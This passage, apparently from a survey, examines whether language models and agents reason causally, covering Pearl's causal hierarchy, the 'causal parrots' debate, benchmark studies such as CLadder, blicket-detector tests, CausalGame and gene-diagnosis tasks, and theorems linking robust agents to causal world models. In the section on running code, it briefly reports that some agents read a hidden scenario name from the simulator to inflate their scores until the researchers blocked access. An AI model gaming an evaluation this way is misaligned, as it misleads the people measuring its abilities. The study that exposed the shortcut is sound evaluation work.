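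Pearl argued in 2018 that systems trained only to fit data remain at the level of association, the lowest of the three. Some had objected that deep learning does more than fit curves, because its designers try to prevent overfitting (matching accidental details of the training data). Pearl replied that the limits of the lowest level apply whatever the objective, as long as the system optimises some property of the observed data without reference to anything outside them. He concluded that no learning machine of the time could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes.

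The argument is sound if the data are passive observations of the variables. A network trained only on records of treatments and recoveries cannot determine which treatment is better. But language models train on text, which includes people's descriptions of causes.

Pearl accepted this point in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, saying that he had not considered that training text could contain causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had asked ChatGPT what would have happened to the executed prisoner if one of the riflemen had not fired. It first digressed about the dangers of shooting people, but after further prompting it explained that the other rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner. Pearl graded this answer A+.

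The theorem doesn't rule this out because a language model observes words rather than patients. Suppose a medical article reports that patients given a drug by lottery recovered faster than the rest. To the model this is a pattern among words, but it is also a report of an intervention, so a model that learns the pattern can correctly answer a question about the drug's effect. Other texts state causes outright, and some work through a causal argument step by step, which could teach a model a method as well as a fact.

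*Causal Parrots* (2023) accepts that text can contain causal facts, but argues that language models only repeat them. Its reasons include the models' lack of physical measurements, their lack of explicit causal assumptions, and the hierarchy theorem. The theorem gives little support to this conclusion when the text includes facts from higher levels of the hierarchy. The lack of explicit assumptions isn't decisive either, since people rarely write theirs down. The charge of repetition is more serious, but it is a claim about how models behave, so testing it requires new problems.

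Pearl made such a claim in the same interview, saying that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch if he gave it a problem about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad. He was judging a model from 2023, and researchers can repeat the test on any later one. In a 2024 interview that *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl* summarises, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors" and distinguished between learning causal models from human text and learning causality from data. That distinction is correct, but people also get most of their causal knowledge from others. Pearl told Mackenzie as much, though he thinks people fit what they read into an innate causal template.

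Researchers still disagree about how much of the original argument holds. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, argue that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that giving agents an engine for causal inference remains a good idea. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the strict version, that virtually all current language models are provably confined to association and that any apparent causal reasoning must come from regularities in their training data. But if those regularities include the results of experiments, the proof doesn't show that the models will get interventional questions wrong. It also doesn't address whether correct answers drawn from such data amount to understanding, which remains in dispute.

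Another reply to Pearl is that a machine can act. *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, an online discussion of the interview, includes the argument that a learner can pick up causal knowledge by acting itself or from records of what somebody knew, decided and did, and what happened next. As with the kidney-stone data, if the records include everything that influenced the decision, an analyst can adjust for it. A learner that acts for itself can also choose its actions at random, so that nothing confounds them. Language agents such as LaMer's already learn from the results of their own actions.

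Pearl puts reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. According to Pearl, without a causal model it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it hasn't tried, or combine what it has learned about actions A and B to predict the effect of doing both.

This is too strong as a description of trained networks, which often generalise to moves and positions they have never seen. But the results of doing A alone and B alone don't logically determine the result of doing both. For example, two medicines that each help may be dangerous together. An agent could try every combination of a few actions, but 20 actions that it can either take or leave give more than a million combinations, so it has to rely on some expectation about how their effects combine.

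## How well language models reason about causes

A language model can answer a causal question correctly in three ways. It may recall a causal fact from its training text, such as that smoking causes cancer. It may compute the answer from a graph and numbers given in the question, as in the kidney stone example. Or it may discover how something works by acting on it, as the woman did in the example when she removed the gadget's lamp. A good score is evidence for one of these abilities only if the test rules out the other two, and many popular tests don't.

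### Recalling causal facts

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan gave GPT-4 only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. They report in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 got 97% of the pairs right, 13 points more than the best earlier method. The earlier methods tried to infer the direction from measurements of the variables. GPT-4 also scored 92% on everyday counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if a woman had touched a fire, and 86% on short stories in which it had to judge whether an event was necessary or sufficient for an outcome.

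Anyone who knows that mountain air is cold can answer the altitude question without inferring anything. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete many of the dataset's entries from memory. Such knowledge is still useful for drawing causal graphs. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) similarly wrote that models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like several experts combined, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

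There seem to be no published scores on these tests for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence is a small experiment in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which used 25 short descriptions of events. In one case, events A and C both happen. C leads to D, which leads to E. A would also have led to E by another route, but C blocks that route. The natural answer is that C caused E, but E would have happened without C, so the "but for" test fails here as it did with the firing squad. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking named the causes fully correctly in 14 of the 25 cases, and o3-mini in only 2. Both models had to answer without explaining their steps, the marking relied on one definition of a cause, and both models are now old.

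### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues hold that recall explains all such successes. Their argument in *Causal Parrots* runs roughly as follows:

1. People write down causal facts, such as that altitude affects temperature.
2. These facts leave regular patterns in text, so that a question about cold mountain air usually comes with an answer about altitude.
3. A model that learns to predict text learns these patterns.
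4. Whenever a language model gets a causal question right, it does so by means of such patterns.
5. Repeating a causal fact is not the same as inferring it, so language models do not reason causally.

Zečević and colleagues call the process that produces causal statements in text a "meta" structural causal model, because its variables contain facts about other causal models. Hardly anyone disputes that text contains causal facts or that language models learn them. The argument depends on their conjecture that these learned facts account for every success the models have on causal questions. In their own experiments, language models from 2023 were weak even at repeating causal facts.

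The conjecture would be refuted if a model solved a problem whose answer appears in no text. Researchers can create such problems by replacing real variables with meaningless names, inventing a mechanism, or generating new data. One could still defend the conjecture by counting general methods of causal reasoning among the "facts" that a model repeats. But statisticians also learn those methods from books, so the conjecture would then apply to people too.

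### Inferring causes from stated correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems about abstract variables. Each problem lists which variables correlate, and the model has to decide whether a causal claim follows.

Suppose that A and C both correlate with B but not with each other. If there are no hidden variables, A and C must both cause B, so the claim that A directly causes B is valid. If instead all three correlate, but A and C are unrelated among cases with the same value of B, then A may cause C through B, C may cause A through B, or B may cause both. A causes B in only one of these three graphs, so the claim doesn't follow from the correlations.

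Only about 15% of the claims are valid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would be right about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the valid claims and seldom accepts an invalid one. Random guessing scores about 20 out of 100, and GPT-4 scored 29. Fine-tuned models did much better on the wording they had trained on, but their scores fell when it changed. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 dropped from 86 to 47 when researchers renamed the variables, and a smaller model dropped from 95 to 55 when they paraphrased the problems.

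Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Without fine-tuning, o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. The scores rose to 84 and 80 when the researchers split the task into four prompts, each covering one step of a standard algorithm:

1. Find out which variables have a direct link.
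2. Identify the common effects, as in the example with A, B and C.
3. Work out the direction of as many other arrows as possible.
4. Check whether the claim is true in every graph that is still possible.

In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues had used the same algorithm with five earlier models. Their results held up when they renamed the variables or paraphrased the problems.

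The results show that a reasoning model can carry out a causal procedure on arbitrary symbols, with some mistakes. The models had no facts about the variables to recall, but they didn't have to think of a method, since even Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's single-prompt version listed the steps of the algorithm. There seem to be no scores yet for the leading models of 2026. Ordinary software has run this algorithm for decades, so a model with access to it wouldn't need to do the steps itself.

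### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, also from 2023, is a program that generates questions on all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a small causal graph, gives some probabilities and asks for a yes-or-no answer. A simplified example is: "Vaccination affects recovery. Of the unvaccinated, 40% recover, and of the vaccinated, 65%. Will vaccination increase the chance of recovery?"

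For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested a series of OpenAI models on them. Guessing would get about half the questions right.

| | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

A random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees, got 87% of the questions right after being trained only on their surface features. These were a question's length, certain words and the first and last numbers. The program had no access to the causal graph. The vaccine question can be answered by comparing 65 with 40 and noticing the word "increase". This shortcut would fail on the kidney-stone data, where the overall figures favour the wrong treatment, but CLadder evidently generates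 few such reversals. For some types of question, the wording alone determines the answer.

The random forest did well on CLadder without causal reasoning, but the language models may not have taken the same shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by deleting information. Without the background and the causal graph, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the remaining information was not enough to calculate an answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

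Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning. But a model that must answer yes or no can make an informed guess. With no sign of a confounder, a statistician would also guess that the treatment with the higher recovery rate was better. A more worrying result is that GPT-5.2 always got one question right until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", and then almost always got it wrong.

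The models also scored close to 50% on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactuals, while the random forest scored 79%. All 13 model versions, from a very small open model to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48% and 53%, although their CLadder scores differ greatly. The models had to reply with one word, and that format may explain the uniform scores better than their causal reasoning does. A high score on CLadder doesn't establish good causal reasoning, because a model can also get one by guessing well.

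### Models and people on the same judgements

CLadder requires statistics that most people have never studied. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) used simpler questions that 48 American undergraduates had already answered. In one version, participants learned that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. They then estimated, for instance, how likely low interest in religion was in a society with high mobility and high urbanisation.

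The questions gave no base rates, so there was no single correct number. But the causal graph implies two patterns. If we know nothing about mobility, learning that a society is urban shouldn't change our estimate of its interest in religion, because the two causes are independent. If we already know that mobility is high, learning that the society is urban should make low interest in religion less likely, because urbanisation accounts for the mobility. Psychologists call this second pattern "explaining away".

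The students deviated from both patterns, treating the causes as if they tended to occur together and explaining away only weakly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't explain away at all. The answers of GPT-4o and Claude also fitted a simple causal model more closely than the students' did. However, the models' answers varied more between subjects such as weather and economics than the students' did, which suggests that the models relied partly on knowledge of those subjects.

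Dettki, Wu and Rehder, three of the same researchers, repeated the comparison with more than 20 models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026). They also replaced the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and added irrelevant sentences. Most models treated the causes as independent and explained away much more strongly than people, who lowered their estimate of one cause by only about 10 points out of 100 when the other was present. Irrelevant text disrupted this pattern in many models, although step-by-step reasoning often restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same answers in every condition.

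This is good evidence that the better models can reason from a causal graph they have just been told about, even when its variables are meaningless. It is less clear that they reason better than people. The students allowed more for causes outside the story, which is often wise outside a laboratory, and the instructions didn't specify whether to ignore such causes. Both studies also used only one kind of graph, with two causes and one effect.

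### Choosing experiments with a blicket detector

The tests described so far give the learner all the evidence. With a "blicket detector", the box that Gopnik's preschoolers watched, the learner can also produce evidence. The objects that set off the box are called blickets. Under an OR rule, any one blicket sets it off, and under an AND rule, all of them must be present together. Four objects give 16 possible sets of blickets, so with two possible rules the learner has to choose among 32 hypotheses.

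AND rules usually take more tests to identify than OR rules. If one object lights up the machine by itself, the learner knows that it is a blicket and that one blicket is enough. If two objects light it up together, the cause could be either one or the combination, so the learner has to test them separately.

According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), language models such as GPT-3 couldn't work out the causal structure in an early version of this test. GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the test into a text game in which the model chose what to put on the machine. Most models did well with OR rules but poorly with AND rules, and chose uninformative experiments. Most made mistakes even when given the results of ideal experiments. Their preference for OR rules resembled that of adults rather than four-year-olds.

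GX-Chen and colleagues treated this preference as a prior that favoured OR too strongly. They had the model list different hypotheses, consider them equally likely, and then choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. This greatly reduced the bias.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults and six models choose their own tests on a similar machine. The researchers called the objects "nexioms" so that the word wouldn't remind anyone of earlier experiments. The table shows how often each learner found both the right objects and the right rule.

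| | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

GPT-5's accuracy on AND rules was well above the adults' average, although Samiei and colleagues describe its accuracy as close to theirs. When GPT-5 succeeded, it needed about as many tests as the adults did (10.4 against 11.2). The researchers emphasise that most models fell short of the "top" human participants, but this comparison means little because they chose those participants for their perfect scores. The models' 24 trials were also four attempts at each of only six arrangements of objects, so the figures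 are less certain than the number of trials suggests.

GPT-5 had to infer which objects were nexioms in a given trial from the results of tests it had chosen, because no text could have contained the answer. This contradicts the conjecture that language models succeed only by repeating causal facts.

### Finding larger hidden mechanisms

With 32 hypotheses, a learner can eliminate the wrong ones one by one. Three tests from 2026 use larger systems, where this is much harder.

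In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *CausaLab* (2026), an agent studies records of invented crystals and experiments on one crystal by changing its properties. It then predicts the resonance frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time on six-variable problems when it had only the records, but the causal graph it proposed scored only 0.47 out of 1. The low score may be partly due to the data, because observations alone often can't determine a graph. When the agent could also experiment, the graph score rose to 0.80, although correct predictions fell to 80%.

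Many agents stopped too early. They left about half of the permitted experiments unused in both successful and failed runs, and the failed runs ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own data. Adding one explicit check of the hypothesis against the data raised accuracy from 48% to 60% on problems with four variables.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models design drones that had to survive bad weather and enemy attacks. In one scenario, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. The agent sees only the drones that come back, and most of these have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna, which is the tempting fix, makes the drone easier to detect. Each agent could test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design.

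The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 68% survival, compared with 52% for random designs and 78–85% for the best possible ones. GPT-5.5 did not improve with more reasoning, scoring 66.8% normally and 65.4% at its highest reasoning setting. Other language models graded the agents' explanations and gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5–7% of sessions. These graders agreed only moderately with one another, but the designs also showed poor reasoning. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 found a weak antenna setting with 70% survival and then submitted a stronger antenna.

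*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the most informative of the three studies, tested agents on artificial organisms with 20 invented genes. Each organism had a fault, such as a gene locked at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits, then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but scored only 55% and 35% respectively on diagnosis.

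An agent can cure an organism without understanding the fault because genes act in chains. If an overactive gene drives a second gene that produces the symptom, blocking the second gene removes the symptom.

Available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms that Gogleva and colleagues used in their wider analysis. Where an experiment could rule out a rival explanation, the agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, yet got only 30% of those diagnoses right. Running a useful experiment was partly luck, because 24% of the agents' experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19% of experiments chosen at random.

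The researchers then gave all seven models the same records of past experiments and two possible faults to choose between. When the models were also told what results each fault would produce, they chose the right one 88–100% of the time. Without that information, they were right only 51–74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models could therefore find and use decisive evidence, but they often couldn't work out what each fault implied, which is the interventional reasoning that a causal model is for. However, answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which left little room to trace effects through 20 genes.

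Current models can work out a small causal mechanism by acting on it, and the best of those tested do so at least as well as ordinary adults. With larger mechanisms, they often find an action that works or make a correct prediction without finding the cause. The three tests compare models with an ideal solution or with simple programs, and people might do badly on them too. One of those programs tried every gene in both directions and had the general form of the equations built in, but it scored only 10% on diagnosis. The tests also leave out the strongest models of December 2026.

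### Running code and analysing real data

A model that can write and run statistical code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, but it still has to choose which variables to adjust for, such as the size of the stone when comparing kidney stone treatments.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) tests causal reasoning on real datasets in two steps. The model, GPT-5.3 in the first trial, receives a causal question, a description of the data and the data file. It has to state in a fixed format how the data can answer the question, and then write Python code that estimates the effect. Separating the steps lets a tester tell a wrong assumption from a wrong calculation.

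*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a way to measure how much running code helps. It compares five set-ups on 231 artificial datasets, ranging from a model that sees a small sample of the data to one that runs code and follows a complete workflow. Another test uses real data from a well-known experiment in which job training raised people's 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. That figure appears in so many publications that a model might recite it from memory, so arriving at it is weak evidence of causal reasoning unless the testers rule out recall, for instance by altering the data.

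In the drone game, five models' survival rates were 6.9 points higher on average when they worked in a harness built for coding. The two harnesses differed in several ways, so the code may not explain the whole gain, and the agents remained well below the best possible result. Tools also gave them new ways to cheat. Some agents read the name of the hidden scenario from the simulator, which raised survival by an average of 18.5 points until Chen and colleagues blocked access to it. The models had no access to the name in the main results.

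Evidence from scientific work is still thin. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports on a study in which AI agents ignored their own experimental results in common chemistry scenarios. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told the magazine that systems based on language models cannot think through events as people do. The gene experiments suggest a narrower weakness. When Gogleva and colleagues showed the models a single decisive result and what each explanation predicted, the models almost always rejected an explanation that the result contradicted. They did much worse when the result did not clearly favor one explanation, usually picking the one whose prediction was slightly closer instead of saying that the result was inconclusive.

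## Whether one of the three abilities brings the others

Lake and colleagues treated fast learning as a product of causal models and learning-to-learn. Some existing systems have only one or two of the three abilities, so the abilities do not always occur together. If each ability always brought the other two, a test of any one would be enough.

### Systems that have only some of the abilities

Tenenbaum's model of the number game can infer the rule "powers of two" from only four examples. Tenenbaum wrote its rules and their prior probabilities himself instead of training it on earlier tasks, and the model does not represent causes. Bayesian Program Learning is a less clear example of few-shot learning without meta-learning, since it learned part of its prior from background alphabets.

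Meta-learning can also occur without few-shot learning. In ordinary training, a hand-designed formula determines how each weight changes at each step. A learned optimiser is a network that computes these changes instead, and an outer loop trains it over many training runs so that later runs go faster. Those runs can still use millions of examples. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists the optimiser among the parts of a learning system that researchers have successfully meta-learned.

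The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, infers causes from data. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are unrelated among cases that are alike in other respects. It checks this with statistical tests, which need many cases. For example, a correlation of 0.1 can be distinguished from chance only with several hundred cases. The algorithm also starts afresh with every dataset, so it doesn't get quicker with experience.

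The network that MAML trained on sine waves both meta-learned and learned from few examples, since it could predict a whole curve from five points. But it learned nothing about causes, because a sine-wave task has nothing to intervene on.

| | Few-shot learning | Meta-learning | Causal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenenbaum's number-game model | yes | no | no |
| Learned optimiser | no | yes | no |
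| PC algorithm | no | no | yes |
| MAML on sine waves | yes | yes | no |

Zayaan S reports a similar split within a single test. In simulated physical scenes, MAML was right 81% of the time when predicting what would happen, but only about 34% when asked what would happen after a change, such as doubling a ball's mass. This is weak evidence because MAML had five examples for the predictions and none for the questions about changes, and because Zayaan S designed the test so that systems without a causal model would fail.

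These systems show that none of the three abilities includes another by definition. But they are all narrow, and a system that handles a wide range of tasks might still need one ability in order to have another.

### Whether causal knowledge speeds up learning

In his Turing lecture, Bengio suggested that a learner with the right causal variables should need to relearn little when the world changes. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) tested this on a problem with just one cause and one effect.

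They give the example of rain and umbrellas. Suppose, for illustration, that people have their umbrellas open on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. It used to rain on 20% of days, and now it rains on 50%. A causal model stores the chance of rain and the chance of an open umbrella in each kind of weather. A reverse model stores the chance of an open umbrella and the chance of rain when umbrellas are open or closed. Both can describe the data perfectly, but they have different amounts to relearn when the chance of rain changes.

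| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model: P(rain) | 20% | 50% |
| Causal model: P(umbrella ∣ rain) | 90% | 90% |
| Causal model: P(umbrella ∣ dry) | 10% | 10% |
| Reverse model: P(umbrella) | 26% | 50% |
| Reverse model: P(rain ∣ umbrella) | 69% | 90% |
| Reverse model: P(rain ∣ no umbrella) | 3% | 10% |

The causal model has to change one number, while the reverse model has to change all three. The difference grows with the number of possible values. If the cause A and the effect B can each take ten values, P(A) has 9 free numbers, because the ten probabilities sum to 1. P(B ∣ A) has 9 free numbers for each value of A, or 90 in total. When only P(A) changes, the causal model relearns 9 numbers, while the reverse model may have to relearn 99 (9 for P(B) and 90 for P(A ∣ B)).

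In the experiment, both models first learned the original probabilities from plentiful data. The researchers then changed P(A) at random and gave the models new examples one at a time. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster, and its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data, the two models performed equally well.

Bengio and colleagues then used this advantage to identify which variable was the cause. After each short series of new examples, an outer loop raised the learner's confidence in whichever model had predicted the examples better while adapting to them. The learner had no information about what had changed, yet its confidence in the correct causal direction rose from 50% to nearly 100% within 500 episodes. So a learner that has the causal model can adapt from a few examples, but this learner needed many changes to identify that model.

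The design of the main experiment favoured the hypothesis, because Bengio and colleagues always changed the cause. They acknowledge that the advantage would have been smaller if P(B ∣ A) had changed. They also gave the learner the right two variables. In a further test, the learner had to recover the variables from mixed signals, but it only needed to find one angle.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the hypothesis that causal models adapt faster is not true in general. Counting the weights that have to change does not prove it, because the usual guarantees for gradient descent depend on how far the weights have to move, not on how many of them move. The causal model has a large advantage when the cause changes. They proved that the squared distance the weights have to move is then at least *K* times as large for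 the reverse model, where *K* is the number of values that each variable can take.

The reverse model can adapt faster when the change is to the effect. If somebody hands out open umbrellas by lottery, whatever the weather, the causal model has to relearn all its numbers for how people react to rain. If each variable has ten values, that means 90 numbers, against 99 for the reverse model, so the count still slightly favours the causal model. But the reverse model adapted faster in one of Le Priol and colleagues' two sets of simulations. In that set, the causal model was still faster on average when they mixed equal numbers of changes to the cause and to the effect.

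*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other models with a comparable structure. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dividing knowledge into separate parts, and less from correctly identifying what causes what. Causal knowledge helps a learner adapt from few examples, but how much depends on what has changed.

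### Whether meta-learning can produce causal inference

Dasgupta and colleagues looked for evidence in the other direction by training a recurrent network with the RL² method, without building in any notion of cause.

In each episode, the agent faced a new causal graph with five variables, one of them hidden. Each variable was a sum of its causes, some added and others subtracted, plus a little noise. The agent had four steps to gather information. In the main version, it chose a visible variable at each step, set it to 5 and saw how the others changed. In the quiz that followed, the environment set one visible variable to −5, and the agent had to pick the visible variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked.

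Correlations can mislead the agent in this quiz. Suppose A raises B and lowers C. If B happens to be −5, A is probably low and C is therefore high. But if somebody sets B to −5, A and C stay near zero, and the agent has no reason to pick C.

The researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on 408 graphs that matched no training graph, even with the variables relabelled. The results had three parts, roughly one for each of Pearl's levels:

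- An agent that could only observe, but could choose which cases to look at, earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone.
- An agent that could intervene did clearly better than the observing agent when a hidden common cause affected the variable in the quiz. Over all graphs, its lead was small.
- An agent that had to say what would have happened in the previous step under a different intervention made use of that step's particular noise, as abduction requires.

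In each version, agents that chose what to examine earned more than agents that examined things picked at random, so they had learned something about how to experiment as well as how to interpret the results.

This agent had all three abilities on a small scale. After the outer loop had trained it across many graphs, it could work out much of a new graph's causal structure from four interventions. Meta-learning brought the other two abilities because the training tasks rewarded them, whereas MAML's sine-wave tasks rewarded only curve fitting. But the training took ten million steps with batches of 1,024. The test graphs also had the same size and the same kinds of influence as the training graphs, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent could work out a different kind of mechanism, such as a machine that needs two blocks at once.

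Dasgupta and colleagues' agents practised by acting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just by imitating records of another's experiments. The records came from an expert program that set each of five variables in turn, worked out the causal graph, and then chose the best action for raising a given variable. Variable D never affected variable E in the training records, even indirectly, but in the hardest test D was the best variable to change to raise E.

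The imitating agent discovered the new link through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best possible ones more often than they matched those of simple rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far. This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent copied a procedure from the records and got the facts about each new graph by carrying it out. It had to act during the test, since observation alone was not enough.

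Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which the deciding feature was always one of the same two. When the third feature decided the reward instead, the model could discover this by experimenting, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows only what the model could do with a well-chosen prompt.

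### What a robust agent must know

These experiments show that causal knowledge can help with fast learning and that meta-learning can produce causal strategies. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent needs causal knowledge if it has to cope with enough distribution shifts, which are differences between the conditions it was trained in and those it is used in.

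In their set-up, an agent's reward depends on its decision and on variables in the environment. A tester can alter the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value or by transforming it, for example by adding 2 to it. The tester can also choose at random between several such changes, with known probabilities. The agent knows which change or mixture is in force but cannot practise under it. Its regret is the average reward it loses compared with the best possible decision.

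According to the theorem, if the agent has zero regret under all these changes, its decisions determine the complete causal graph of everything that affects the reward, along with all the probabilities. If the regret is small, they determine an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak causal links. The model's errors shrink in proportion to the regret. Like the hierarchy theorem, this theorem has negligibly rare exceptions.

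The proof gives a method for working out the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent bets on whether the water in the kitchen gadget will be hot, and wins a point if it is right. The tester wants to find *p*, the chance of hot water when somebody holds the button down.

1. The tester announces that she will hold the button down, and the agent bets on "hot". This reveals only that *p* is at least 1/2.
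2. She then announces a mixture. With probability *q* she will just hold the button down, and otherwise she will also replace the water with cold water. The chance of hot water is now *qp*.
3. She lowers *q* until the agent switches its bet to "cold". An agent with zero regret switches when *qp* = 1/2. If this happens at *q* = 0.625, then *p* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
4. She repeats the procedure with the button blocked. If the chance of hot water is different, the button affects the water.

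The tester can learn what she wants to know from the agent's bets, without looking at the water. She can map the rest of the graph by changing other variables in the same way.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the variables that its reward depends on. Betting and diagnosing from a scan meet this condition, but steering a car does not. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the result to some problems in which actions do change the environment. The theorem also assumes that no single decision is best in every environment, since an agent could otherwise ignore its surroundings. The tester also has to know the reward function and all the relevant variables, including all common causes.

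Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent decides correctly under every intervention, a tester who sees only its decisions can work out how variables that nobody reports to her affect one another. The result may seem almost circular because such an agent obviously knows a lot about interventions, but it is not obvious that its decisions alone would reveal these effects.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem applies only to agents that cope well with every possible change to every relevant variable, which no person or machine does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. An agent that has to work in only one setting may need very little causal knowledge. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 artificial organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them.

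The theorem also doesn't imply that a good few-shot learner already has a causal model. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She must already know how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms if she has to make good decisions at once, but she can get some of this information from the patients if she can study a few of them first. For a learner that receives new data in each environment, the theorem implies only that the old and new data together contain the causal model.

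### What a general agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. In the paper, a world model gives the probability of each possible next state after any action in any state.

The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth *n* is the length of the longest list. For every goal up to this depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine every probability *P* in the world model with an error of at most

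√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate at depth 1,001 must contain an estimate of the probability that is accurate to within 0.07.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one goal to the other. Suppose that a robot can push a door that sometimes opens. The tester lets it choose whether to aim for the door opening at most *r* times in its next 100 pushes or more than *r* times. The robot's first action must show which goal it chose. A perfect robot picks the more likely one. If it picks "more than *r*" up to *r* = 69 and "at most *r*" from *r* = 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

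An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model. To choose between two doors, it has to know which one is more likely to open, but not how likely either is to open. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover a world model from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They also tested agents that broke the theorem's conditions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the world model with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state. The proof for random agents requires them to achieve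 at least half the best possible success rate. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a partial world model from an agent's competence on a limited set of tasks.

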